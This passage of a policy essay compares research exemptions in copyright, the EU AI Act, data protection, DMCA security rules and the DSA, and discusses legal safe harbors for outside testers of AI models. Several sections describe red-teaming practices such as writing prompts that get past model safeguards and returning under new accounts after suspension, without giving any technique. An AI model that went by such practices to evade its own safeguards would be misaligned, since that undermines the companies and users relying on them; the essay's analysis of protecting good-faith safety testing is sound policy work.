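The district judge reasoned that Ross's use of the headnotes was not transformative because it helped develop a competing tool (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit*, 2026). Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, objected that the judge had confused the purpose of the copying with its effect on the market. If competition counts against a company under both purpose and market effect, any company that enters the copyright holder's market starts with two factors against it.

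The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld the ruling on September 29, 2026. It was the first US appeals court to decide a fair use case about AI training. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) said that Ross had wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and had used its material for a very similar purpose. She called the use "minimally transformative at best", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). The court saw training as an intermediate step toward a commercial product.

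A lot depends on how generally a judge describes the purpose. Ross could truthfully say that it copied the headnotes to teach a program which passages answer a question, something Westlaw's customers don't do with them. Thomson Reuters could say, just as truthfully, that Ross copied them to build a legal research service like Westlaw. A purpose test for research would have the same problem, since a company can describe almost any training run as an attempt to learn something.

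The decision probably doesn't settle much for chatbots and image generators. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court explicitly said the case was not about generative AI, though copyright lawyers expect others to test how far its reasoning goes. *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies* (Robertson, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the same court had refused to block UpCodes, a business that publishes building codes, from using copyrighted technical standards, and had found the use transformative. So in this court, at least, being a business doesn't rule out fair use.

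The next major decision may come in the New York Times's case against OpenAI and Microsoft, which has reached summary judgment, when a judge can rule without a trial. The Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI's defense in September 2026. ARL and the American Library Association joined a brief supporting fair use on October 30, presumably because scholars rely on the same defense. In late November, Giella still described it as unsettled whether training generative models is lawful.

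### The EU AI Act's research exclusions

The EU's AI Act has two exclusions for research, and neither depends on who the researcher is. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that serve solely scientific research and development, along with their outputs. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. This work doesn't have to be scientific, but the exclusion doesn't cover tests under real-world conditions.

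Quintais explains that legislators gave their reasons in recital 25. They wanted to support innovation, respect the freedom of science and avoid obstructing research before a product exists. Recital 109 extends the idea to the duties on general-purpose AI models. People who develop or use models for non-professional or scientific research purposes don't have to comply, though the recital encourages them to.

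A large developer can use these exclusions too. If it trains a hundred experimental models, measures how they behave and deletes them, Article 2(8) covers this work as fully as it would a university's, even if the developer publishes nothing.

The exclusions narrow once other people receive the model. "Making available on the market" means supplying a system or model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and the supply can be free. So a company that posts a free model online may have placed it on the market, even if it hopes scientists will be the main users.

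### Models that stay inside the company

It is less clear whether a research exemption applies when a developer uses a model every day but never releases it. Suppose a company trains a powerful model and for a year lets only its own engineers use it, to write code for its products and help design its next models. The work began as research, and the company has not sold the model.

The case for leaving such a model outside the Act starts with the definitions. The main duties on general-purpose models fall on providers who place them on the market, and this company has not done so. "Putting into service" includes a developer's own use, but the definition refers to AI systems, not models. On this reading, lawmakers chose to regulate what companies supply to others and not their internal work.

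The opposing argument is that engineers use the model through an interface, with tools and instructions, and that together these make up an AI system that the company has put into service for itself. Recital 97 treats a developer's own model as being on the market when the developer builds it into a system that it sells or puts into service. It exempts purely internal processes only if they are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the company's commercial software is arguably essential to its products. The Act also requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for the most powerful class, which may happen before any release.

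The first argument seems better for a model that researchers use only in experiments, and the opposing argument seems better for one that does everyday commercial work. However, recital 97 can guide the interpretation of the articles but can't create a duty by itself. A developer could reasonably argue that the articles don't cover a model it has never supplied to anyone.

The dispute shows a weakness in judging purpose by whether a product is on the market. A rule for consumer products can start to apply when they reach consumers, but some of the risks of a powerful model arise while it is still in the laboratory. If a model can help people break into computers, someone might steal it or an employee might misuse it before the company has sold anything.

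### What counts as research in data protection law

Photographs of faces are personal data, so all four researchers with the million photographs may need to comply with data protection law as well as copyright law. Subject to safeguards, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets those doing scientific research reuse data collected for another purpose, keep it longer than usual and sometimes refuse to delete it. Its articles do not define scientific research, but recital 159 favors a broad interpretation that includes privately funded research.

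The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines scientific research as any research that can "reasonably" be described as scientific, whether it is publicly or privately funded, commercial or non-commercial. This can include applied research and technological development. Public health studies must be in the public interest. The House of Lords had wanted to apply that condition to all scientific research, but the government removed the broader requirement in the House of Commons.

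Under British law, then, the company's study of images of doctors may count as scientific research for data protection purposes even though the company intends to profit from it, but the profit motive probably disqualifies it from the copyright exception in Section 29A. Each rule makes sense alone, since one protects the people in the pictures and the other protects the photographers' income, but researchers can't assume that passing one test means they will pass the other.

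The EU is still negotiating its own definition of research. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding one to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would simplify several digital laws. According to Wyber, the proposal covers research that supports innovation, including technological development and demonstration. The work may serve a commercial interest, but it must add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in new ways, aim to contribute to society's knowledge and wellbeing, and follow the ethical standards of its field.

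This would cover a great deal of corporate work. Most new software applies existing knowledge in some new way, and most companies would say they contribute to wellbeing. The ethical standards may do more to exclude careless projects, but only in fields that have clear standards.

The two members of the European Parliament in charge of the file disagree on how to define research. Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative, has proposed a definition based on the OECD's definition of research and development, which covers work that is new, creative, systematic, uncertain in its outcome, and transferable or reproducible. Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat, would remove the sentence on commercial interests and limit research to autonomous work in the public interest. Her version is closer to a status test, because deciding whether research is autonomous means looking at who controls it.

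Other members want to delete the definition because they fear it would weaken data protection. Some members want the text to say explicitly that developing and testing AI can be scientific research, while others, from the far left and far right, want to exclude AI development. Wyber sees a tension between such an exclusion and the Commission's campaign to attract AI researchers to Europe. He wants a definition because without one, regulators and courts would draw the line case by case. He writes as an advocate for libraries and researchers, but that uncertainty would affect companies too.

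EU governments agreed on their position on the Digital Omnibus on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the next stage is three-way talks between the Council, the Parliament and the Commission. Those talks had not started by November 27, when Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* called for further changes. The organization, which represents public research funders and research institutions, wants lawmakers to define research by the nature of the activity and its methods, however close it is to practical use. It worries that the emphasis on innovation could leave out basic research and attempts to reproduce earlier results.

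The outcome could also affect copyright law. The Commission is consulting on a common EU copyright exception for research, and Wyber expects any definition in the GDPR to become a reference point for it.

### Who checks the purpose

Researchers declare their own purposes, and they have an incentive to describe them in terms that qualify for an exemption. British tax relief for research and development gives some idea of how often such claims are wrong, because companies decide in the first instance which projects to include. The UK's tax authority estimated that error and fraud made up about 17 percent of the relief for 2020–21. That rate is high, but most of the money still went to qualifying work. A copyright exemption would be harder to police, since a tax inspector can demand a company's records and a photographer usually can't.

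Supporters of a purpose test reply that courts needn't take a researcher's word about the purpose of the work. Ross ran advertisements comparing its service with Westlaw at similar prices, and its executives hoped customers would switch, which left little doubt about its aims. But Ross had already launched a product by then. A company that is still experimenting leaves much less evidence of its purpose, and may not have decided what it will sell.

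A better reply is to look at the methods, as Science Europe proposes. Someone studying how image models portray doctors should have a question, a way of choosing the photographs and a plan for analyzing them. An outsider can assess all of these without guessing at motives. A company that downloads everything it can find in case it proves useful would have trouble producing such a plan. A determined company could still write one for show, but its false claim would take more work to make and be easier to disprove.

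The judge in *Bartz* said that you can't "bless yourself" with a research purpose and then take any textbook you want, since this would destroy academic publishing. His remark supports requiring lawful access, as Singapore and the UK both do, more than it supports excluding companies, because a university that downloaded pirated textbooks would do the same damage.

### Mixed purposes

Most company research has more than one purpose. An engineer who studies bias in an image model may want to publish the findings, improve the product and avoid a lawsuit. The words "sole purpose" in Section 29A and "solely" in Article 2(6) exclude most such projects. Taken literally, they would also exclude a university scientist who plans to patent a discovery.

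If any scientific aim is enough to qualify for an exemption, a company can attach a small study to a large commercial training run and claim the exemption for both. Lawmakers could require research to be the main purpose, but someone would then have to weigh one purpose against another, and the parties would argue over how to do it.

Separating the uses is more practical. The company could rely on the exemption for the copies it needs for the bias study, and get a license or use another exception for those it needs to improve the product. The *Bartz* judge did something similar when he considered training separately from the permanent library. This works well when the uses involve different teams or files, but badly when one model serves both purposes, because no one can say which part of the model belongs to the research.

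### When the purpose changes

Ross began as a student competition entry and became a business. Research often turns into a business, and lawmakers generally want it to, since useful discoveries ought to reach the public. The question is whether an exemption that was valid at the start should still protect the work once it becomes commercial.

Most purpose tests, as written, allow for a change of purpose. In the UK and Singapore, researchers lose the exemption for copies they use for something else. Under the AI Act, duties can begin when a developer puts a research model on the market. Researchers have to comply with the ordinary rules once their purpose changes, but they don't have to predict the change.

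This is fair for stored copies and reasonably easy to apply. The company can delete the photographs or pay for them before it builds a product. A trained model is harder to deal with, because the company can delete every photograph and still keep what the model learned from them. If selling the model does not involve making or using another copy of the photographs, a rule about copies may not apply. Lawmakers who want to prevent this would have to regulate the model as well.

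Rights holders also need to know when the purpose has changed. The TRAIN Act, a US bill that Giella describes, would partly help by letting copyright holders see the training records of generative models to learn whether a developer used their work. Senators from both parties introduced it in 2025, and a House version followed in January 2026. A photographer could use those records to discover that her pictures had moved from a bias study into a commercial model, which she would probably never learn otherwise.

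## The case for protecting anyone who tests AI systems in good faith

An AI company can see most of what a tester does with its chatbot because every prompt goes through its servers, whereas a photographer can rarely see what a company does with her pictures. That visibility makes it easier to judge testers by how they behave, and to give a professor, a hobbyist and an employee of a rival company the same protection for the same conduct.

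### Why it helps to let anyone test

Nobody knows in advance who will find a serious flaw. Longpre and colleagues argue that a company's own safety team may be too small and too uniform to represent users around the world. They list problems that outsiders found in released models, including leaks of private data and safeguards that worked badly in languages with little text online.

Many of these outsiders, but not all, worked at universities. Reid Southen, the artist Midjourney repeatedly suspended, works in film and is the only one of the paper's 23 authors listed without an institution. An exemption limited to universities and nonprofits would not have protected him, even though a film artist is well placed to notice when an image generator reproduces frames from films.

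In August 2023 more than 2,000 people, from security professionals to community college students, tested models from eight companies at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. The companies had agreed to the event, so they evidently saw some value in testers without credentials, though the event isn't evidence of how they would have treated the same people testing without permission.

A researcher's job is also a poor guide to the risk they pose. A doctoral student might publish a dangerous flaw before the developer can fix it, while an amateur might report the same flaw privately and wait. An exemption based on status would protect only the student, even though the amateur's approach is better for the public.

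### How software security moved toward judging conduct

Section 1201(g), a permanent exemption that Congress wrote into the 1998 Act, depends partly on who the researcher is. It lets people break a digital lock to study encryption if they obtained the copy lawfully, needed to break the lock for the research, made a good-faith effort to get permission first and violated no other law. A court then considers whether they study encryption, work in the field or have suitable training or experience. It also considers whether they told the copyright owner what they found, and whether they published it in a way that advances knowledge or one that helps people infringe.

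Training and employment are factors here, not requirements, so a self-taught cryptographer can cite experience instead. But an outsider who finds a weakness by chance is in a worse position than a professional who did the same thing.

A university post did not always protect researchers from legal threats either. In 2000 a music industry group invited the public to try to defeat its proposed methods of marking digital music. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleagues largely succeeded. In 2001 the Recording Industry Association of America warned them that publishing their results could expose them to legal action under the DMCA. They withdrew their paper from one conference and went to court. After the industry said it would not sue, they presented the paper at another conference that August.

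The later exemption for good-faith security research does not mention training or employment. The first broad version, in 2015, covered only certain products, such as consumer devices, cars and some medical devices, but later rulemakings removed that list. In 2021 the Librarian of Congress also dropped a condition that had denied the exemption to anyone who broke another law during the research. The exemption now warns instead that researchers may still be liable under those other laws, so a minor breach of another law no longer turns lawful lock-breaking into a violation of Section 1201.

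The Justice Department's 2022 policy on charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act includes a definition of good faith, which Longpre and colleagues quote. It closely follows the exemption's conditions on purpose, harm and the use of findings. The policy excludes, for example, someone who looks for flaws in order to extort the owner, even if they call it research.

Neither the exemption nor the policy requires an affiliation, so both cover an employee who tests a competitor's product, as long as the employee behaves properly. This already happens on a large scale. Since 2014, a Google team called Project Zero has looked for flaws in other companies' software, including Apple's and Microsoft's. It normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Google may well welcome the embarrassment this causes its competitors, but the work still makes their customers'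 software safer.

The exemption is a stronger protection than the charging policy. It is a regulation, so a researcher can rely on it in court against a claim under Section 1201. The charging policy is an instruction to federal prosecutors that the department can withdraw, and it gives defendants no rights. It also doesn't bind the states. In 2021 Missouri's governor called for the prosecution of a St. Louis newspaper reporter who had found teachers' Social Security numbers in the code of a state website. The reporter had told the state and held his story until it fixed the problem. A local prosecutor eventually declined to bring charges.

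Legislators can offer researchers more protection than this by writing the conduct test into criminal law. Portugal did so in December 2025, when it amended its cybercrime law so that security research is not punishable if it meets certain conditions. The researcher must report the flaw promptly, do no more than is necessary to find it, and delete any data obtained in the process.

All these rules were written for security flaws, so they leave out much of AI testing. A chatbot that reveals another customer's messages has a security flaw, but one that gives worse medical advice to women than to men probably doesn't, even though it could hurt more people.

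### The petition for AI research and why its refusal helped

In 2023, Jonathan Weiss petitioned to close this gap with an exemption for research on bias and other harmful behavior in generative AI. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) lists his request among seven new classes that the Copyright Office opened for comment in that rulemaking.

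His influential supporters included the National Telecommunications and Information Administration and the Justice Department's computer crime section, which wrote to the Office in favor of protecting good-faith research on harmful AI output. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group whose founding members include Google and HackerOne, urged the Office to clarify how the law applied to testers.

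The Register of Copyrights still recommended against the exemption, because she did not think Section 1201 was causing the problem. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, her reasoning was good news for researchers, because she concluded that common research techniques do not by themselves violate Section 1201. These include writing prompts that get past a model's safeguards and opening a new account after the company has suspended the old one.

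The Center runs the Hacking Policy Council, so it had an interest in calling the result a partial win, but its argument seems right. An exemption would have lasted three years and might have come with conditions, such as a limit on who could use it, like the one for text and data mining. If a technique doesn't break the law, a journalist, a hobbyist or a competitor can use it as freely as a professor, and nobody has to apply for renewal.

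However, the Register's interpretation does not bind the courts, which could read the statute differently. It also does not cover contracts or the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and a tester who opens a new account after a suspension takes a risk under both. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company accessed Facebook's computers without authorization when it continued to use them after Facebook told it to stop. An AI company could make a similar argument against a tester who returns under another name.

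The current rulemaking does not seem to include AI testing. Gayed mentions classes for captioning, disc playback, smart TVs, video games and repair. Van der Sar, in *Funimation Shutdown Fuels Push for DMCA Exemption to Legally Rip Anime Content*, adds a group of petitions to let people replace digital films they can no longer watch. Neither writer mentions a class for AI research, though neither lists all ten classes. Unless one of the remaining classes covers AI, researchers who test for bias will have to rely on the Register's 2024 interpretation until at least 2030.

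### What the safe harbor proposal would require

Longpre and colleagues look to the companies for a solution, since the companies' own terms are a large part of the problem. They extend the Justice Department's definition of good faith to cover testing for any behavior that a company's usage policy forbids a model to produce. Testing for hate speech or plagiarism would then have the same protection as testing for stolen passwords.

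The legal half of the proposal protects researchers from lawsuits by the company. If someone else takes legal action against a researcher, the company also promises to say publicly that the researcher acted in good faith. This is useful because the company can supply evidence for the defense even though it can't waive another party's claims.

Researchers would have to do several things in return:

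- test only the systems that the company has listed as open to testing
- report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for longer if publishing them would be illegal
- avoid disrupting the service, destroying data or making it worse for other users
- stop if they come across other people's data, report it at once and delete their copies

Most of these duties are easier to check than a researcher's purpose. The company knows when it received a report and has logs of what the researcher typed. If the two sides disagree, a judge can look at dates and records instead of guessing what the researcher hoped to achieve. A careful researcher can also keep her own records from the first day, which gives her some of the certainty a professor would have under a status test.

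The proposal leaves companies with considerable power because each one writes the disclosure policy researchers must follow. Longpre and colleagues don't want a company to be the only judge of good faith, but a company could still list very few systems as open to testing, or demand silence for so long that the findings are out of date by the time they are published. Long delays are a bigger problem with AI models because a company may replace a model within months. A common disclosure standard would reduce this risk. In a 2025 follow-up on reporting AI flaws, Longpre and a larger group proposed standard report forms and a way to share reports with every developer whose models might have the same flaw.

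Company promises can't protect anyone from criminal charges. Producing certain images is a crime in some places even when the purpose is to test a safeguard, so Longpre and colleagues want governments to issue guidance or, where appropriate, create safe harbors in law. The British government proposed such a protection in November 2025, in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. The amendment would let ministers authorize AI developers and child protection groups to test whether models can produce images of child sexual abuse. This protection depends on vetting the testers, and few people would want a rule based only on conduct for material so harmful to create.

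### Who decides when a company suspends an account

The other half of the proposal deals with account access, because a promise not to sue is of little use to a researcher who can no longer log in. Companies would try not to suspend good-faith researchers, would not restrict research for being against their interests, and would give researchers a transparent way to appeal.

Researchers' accounts are harder to protect than their legal rights, because companies usually decide whether to suspend an account while the testing is still going on. A court can take a year to study the evidence, but a company's automated system has to respond immediately to a series of alarming prompts. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to deal with this.

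Under one proposal, outside bodies such as universities, government agencies or nonprofits would approve researchers before they start. Each would have its own access keys, could admit whomever it trusted, and would be responsible for any misuse of those keys. A suggested pilot would run through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program that gives researchers computing power and other tools and already works with both AI companies and nonprofits.

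Having universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers would take the choice of researchers away from the companies they study. But it weakens the conduct test, because Southen would have needed one of these institutions to vouch for him before he started. The researchers themselves warn that the arrangement would be severely limited if companies chose only a few partners or left out their critics.

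The alternative is to let people appeal after they are suspended. Companies would publish their criteria, answer within a set time and give reasons, and ideally someone independent would review the decision. This fits a conduct test much better because the reviewer can look at what the person did. The researcher loses access while the appeal is pending, but anybody with an account can appeal.

### What was wrong with the access programs

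Companies can reply that they already give outsiders access through researcher programs, some of which offer free credits or deeper access to models. Longpre and colleagues welcome these programs but do not think they can replace independent testing. Because the company chooses the participants, it can favor people who share its views, and researchers who depend on its goodwill have a reason to soften their criticism.

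Researchers said that knowing someone at OpenAI seemed to improve an applicant's chances of getting permission to test its systems. Some applicants never received a reply, perhaps because the companies had assigned too few staff to read the applications. This evidence comes from informal conversations, so it can't show how common favoritism was. But whatever the reason for the silence, a researcher who gets no reply must either give up or test without permission.

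Fear of losing an account can also change what people study. Longpre and colleagues describe an incentive to choose milder attacks over more dangerous ones, and text over images, because the results are less likely to upset anyone. Some researchers share sensitive findings only with close contacts because they don't know what they may publish. Both practices leave the public less informed about the most serious flaws.

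In an article for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech center at Columbia University, several of the same researchers point out that people who plan to misuse a model don't face this dilemma, because they don't worry about the terms of service. Strict enforcement can therefore leave criminals understanding a model's weaknesses better than the people trying to fix them do.

### What companies offered in 2024 and what has changed

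In March 2024, most of the seven companies studied offered outside testers some protection, but usually only for traditional security research, such as finding ways into other people's accounts.

| Company | Protection for outside testers | Known to have suspended a researcher | Appeals process found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research, model vulnerability research and academic work on model safety | Yes | Yes |
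| Google | Security research | No | No |
| Anthropic | Security research, with the company as sole judge of good faith | Yes | No |
| Meta | Security research, with the company as sole judge of good faith | No | No |
| Cohere | Permission to stress-test its models if testers disclose flaws properly, but no explicit legal promise | No | No |
| Inflection | None | Yes | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | Yes, most often | Yes |

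In OpenAI's wording, "model vulnerability research" describes an activity that anyone can do, but "academic model safety research" suggests that the researcher should belong to a university, or at least work like an academic. Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous. An independent tester who wanted to measure bias would have had good reason to ask whether the work was covered before starting.

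The "no" entries for suspensions mean only that the researchers had not heard of any. Meta's Llama models were easier to test without an account because people could download them and run them on their own machines. Even so, Llama 2's license ended a user's rights if they used the model's output in intellectual property litigation. Midjourney threatened in its terms to recover its costs from users who knowingly infringed someone's rights, which was discouraging for artists testing for plagiarism.

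Companies have since opened more ways to report flaws in a model's behavior, though many limit who can take part. In August 2024 Anthropic began inviting researchers to look for general ways around its safeguards, with rewards of up to $15,000, and in 2025 it raised the maximum to $25,000. OpenAI ran similar programs in 2025 to test its safeguards on dangerous biological information, and also chose the participants. These programs pay people for work that might once have gotten their accounts banned. But they protect only invited testers looking for particular flaws, and a safe harbor would extend that protection to people the company doesn't know.

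The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, contains a broader promise. Signatories that make the most powerful models agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent outside evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. A company normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

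The Code thus combines both halves of the safe harbor proposal with a limit on enforced silence. Its weakness is that companies select the evaluators using their own published criteria. The promise does not protect a hobbyist who has not applied, and a competitor would struggle to show that it is independent.

### HackerOne's framework and tests by rival companies

HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programs for other organizations, published its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January 2026. Any organization can adopt this standard set of promises. An organization that does so agrees to treat good-faith AI testing as authorized, take no legal action over it, waive conflicting terms of service, and support the researcher if a third party brings a claim. The promises cover only AI systems that the organization owns or controls.

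This is very close to the legal safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed. Having the same wording everywhere helps researchers, who can learn one set of rules instead of studying every company's terms. Adoption is voluntary, though, so the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to sign up. HackerOne earns its money from organizations that invite testers, so it has a commercial reason to promote the idea, although that doesn't make the terms any worse.

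None of these promises depends on who employs the tester, so an AI company could claim protection for testing a rival that had adopted the framework, provided the company reported its findings and followed the rules. It might be harder to determine whether the company acted in good faith, because a developer that tests a competitor's model for dangerous behavior also learns how the model works and might use that knowledge to improve its own.

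*Wired* reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models for breaking its terms, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still let OpenAI use the models for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Later that month, the two companies published the results of tests they had run on each other's models, for which they had agreed to relax some of the usual safeguards.

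The arrangement worked because both companies consented. A smaller company would have less to offer in exchange, and a bitter rival might refuse. A conduct test could allow the safety testing without consent if it also covered how the tester used the results. The tester could report a dangerous flaw and publish it after the agreed delay, but could not use the model's answers to train a competing product. The security exemption already limits the use of findings in a similar way.

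### Bad actors who claim good faith

Anyone can say they were only doing research. In 2016, two hackers took the data of 57 million Uber users and drivers and demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty program, which rewards people for reporting flaws, and had them sign confidentiality agreements. This made them look like helpful researchers. Both later pleaded guilty to federal charges, and a jury convicted Uber's former security chief of covering up the breach.

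This is a serious objection to any rule that accepts a person's own description of what they did, but a conduct test doesn't have to accept that description. The hackers copied far more data than they needed to prove that the flaw existed, and they asked for money to keep quiet. Either fact would disqualify them under the rules above. A status test would have excluded them too, but it would also have excluded an honest stranger who found the same flaw, took nothing and reported it to Uber.

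Longpre and colleagues add that researchers are protected only if they can justify their actions afterward. Someone who steals data or sells a method of attack can't do that, and is in the same legal position as before. Drawing on an earlier proposal for social media research, Longpre and colleagues argue that a safe harbor designed this way would not enable additional malicious use. A criminal might still falsely claim to be doing research, hoping to confuse a court or delay an investigation. But to make the claim believable, they would have to report the flaw promptly, which would help the company fix it.

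The reply is less convincing for account suspensions, because some harm happens before anyone can review the activity. If a stranger repeatedly asks a model how to make a dangerous virus, the company can't wait 90 days to see whether they submit a report. It should be free to suspend the account first and hear an appeal later, or to require advance approval for that kind of test. The Knight First Amendment Institute article also accepts that companies may need to review some exemptions before testing begins.

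Most tests are far less dangerous than that. A person who checks whether a chatbot gives women worse medical advice, or whether an image generator copies film stills, can do little damage while the company investigates. In these cases, the company could leave the account open while checking the logs, and suspend it only if it finds something other than research.

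## The case for approving researchers and auditors individually

Supporters of vetting want someone to check the researcher, the project and the security arrangements before granting access to records of what millions of people looked at online, a company's trade secrets, or a model that could help someone make a weapon. A company can close a tester's account, but it can't take back private data that the tester has already copied. This rarely matters when a tester asks a chatbot for medical advice, because the tester sees only what any customer sees.

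### When a university post or a promise is not enough

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, offered Facebook users a personality quiz through an app. About 270,000 people installed the app, which also collected information about their friends. Facebook later estimated that the app might have accessed data on up to 87 million people. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook said he had described the app as a research tool for psychologists.

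Kogan ran the project through his own company, but his university post probably made it look more trustworthy. Passing on the data broke Facebook's rules, so a conduct test would have counted against him, but only after the data was gone. Someone vetting the project could have asked who was paying for it, why it needed data about the users' friends, and where he would keep the files. Kogan might have lied, but a reviewer could also have made him analyze the data on a secure server without taking a copy, which would have protected people even from a dishonest researcher.

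A law that forces companies to hand over records is also easier to defend if a regulator has vetted the people who will receive them. Voluntary access has proved unreliable. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that Twitter, now X, withdrew its free data feed for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, the following year.

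### The conditions in Article 40

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) creates such a right. It applies to online platforms and search engines that reach about 45 million people in the EU, or a tenth of the population. Under Article 40(4), they must give vetted researchers non-public data for studying "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and for judging how well the companies deal with those risks. An applicant has to:

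- belong to a research organisation, as the EU's copyright directive defines it
- be independent of commercial interests
- disclose who funds the research
- show that they can keep the data secure and confidential
- show that the project needs the data requested, for the period requested
- use the data only to study systemic risks or the measures against them
- promise to publish the results free of charge within a reasonable time

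Approval covers one project. A professor who gets data on teenagers' feeds has to apply again to study political advertising.

Article 40 therefore adds vetting to a status test and a purpose test. Its commercial condition is stricter than copyright law's, which disqualifies a body only if a company both controls it and sees its results early. In *The European Commission has adopted a delegated act on access to data*, the Polish regulator UKE sums up the criteria for platform data as membership of an independent scientific institution and no commercial ties. That may overstate the rule, because the Act requires applicants to disclose their funding but doesn't expressly ban company grants. Still, a regulator could reasonably refuse a researcher whose sponsor stood to gain from the data.

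Suppose the four researchers with the million photographs now want to know which Instagram users see pictures of women doctors. Only Meta, which owns Instagram, has those records. The university researcher can apply for them. The nonprofit can apply if it counts as a research organisation and can show that its funding from the AI company doesn't compromise its independence. The company and the hobbyist can't apply, however well they would protect the data.

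### From application to data

The Commission set out the procedure in a delegated act, which adds detailed rules to a law. It published the act in July 2025, more than two years after the EU adopted the DSA (van de Kerkhof, 2025, *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access*). Researchers have been able to apply since October 29, 2025.

The university researcher must first work out what data to request. The delegated act's examples go well beyond posts and comments, and include what individual users saw, the data behind recommendations and the results of tests on new features. Platforms have to publish catalogs of their data to help applicants. But Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS considers the catalogs underdeveloped and highly superficial so far, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Bruns's (2026) notes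 on her September 2026 lecture.

The researcher then writes the application, which according to Weller needs a data management plan, an assessment of the privacy risks and compliance with international security standards. A researcher who wants to compare Instagram with TikTok has to apply twice.

She can apply to the regulator in her own country, which makes an initial assessment and forwards the application, or directly to the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base. For Instagram, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, which makes the final decision in both cases. Coimisiún na Meán expects many applications because many of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so it encourages researchers in the EU to apply through their own country's regulator, according to its *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. The Irish regulator accepts documents only in English or Irish.

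The Irish regulator normally has 80 working days to decide. If it approves the project, it sends Meta a formal request that specifies the data, the deadline and the means of access. Meta then has 15 days to ask for changes. It can object only that it doesn't have the data, or that supplying the data would seriously weaken its security or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. It also has to suggest another way to meet the request. The regulator rules on the objection within 15 days, so Meta can't veto the request. If they still disagree, the delegated act provides for mediation.

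Depending on how sensitive the data is, the researcher may receive a copy or have to analyze it in a secure environment that she can't take files out of. The regulator can end her access if she stops meeting the conditions.

Platforms can also dispute what counts as data, because neither the Act nor the delegated act defines the word. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that companies exploit this to limit "data" to aggregated, anonymized datasets that they have defined in advance. The Instagram study couldn't be done with such datasets, since an average for all users can't show whether the platform treats some of them differently.

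### A wider route for public data

Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on a platform, such as public posts. Researchers apply directly to the company and don't have to belong to a research organisation, so think tanks and campaign groups can qualify. Applicants must still be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and ask for no more than they need. The hobbyist could apply this way, although a private individual may struggle to prove that a home computer is secure.

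These lighter conditions make sense because the privacy risk is lower. But here the platform handles the applications, and it may not want the research to happen. Weller said that companies have widely different procedures, don't always respond to researchers, and disagree about which data is public.

In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. That December it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, one of which was obstructing this kind of research. It has also accepted binding commitments from the shopping site AliExpress. A right to public data therefore needs an active regulator to enforce it, even though no regulator approves the applicants.

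### No approvals in the first ten months

National regulators had received 49 applications under Article 40(4) by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most sought data from social media platforms on subjects such as illegal content, advertising and AI features. No researcher had obtained any data by then. A Commission official told Brandstätter (*First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026) that regulators were getting closer to granting access after a difficult start.

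By mid-September, regulators still had not approved any applications, according to Weller. Even an application that arrived on May 19 would have reached the 80-day limit around then. Some decisions may not technically have been late, because regulators question researchers over several rounds before they consider an application for approval, but that distinction hardly matters to a doctoral student with three years of funding.

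These figures show that the system has been slow, but they can't show whether it protects people's data or produces good research, because nobody has received any data through it.

### Applying Article 40 to ChatGPT

Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026. Weller called this label odd, but the Digital Services Act has no separate category for AI services. OpenAI's main duties for ChatGPT should begin in December 2026, four months after the designation. A vetted researcher could then ask OpenAI for non-public data on, for example, which news sources ChatGPT shows people before an election.

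Article 40 is less useful for checking whether a model could help someone make a virus, or whether the model's developer could keep it from being stolen. Those checks may require access to the model itself and to the company's internal security records. A company is unlikely to give a stranger that access, and most people would not want it to.

### What auditors can check at each level of access

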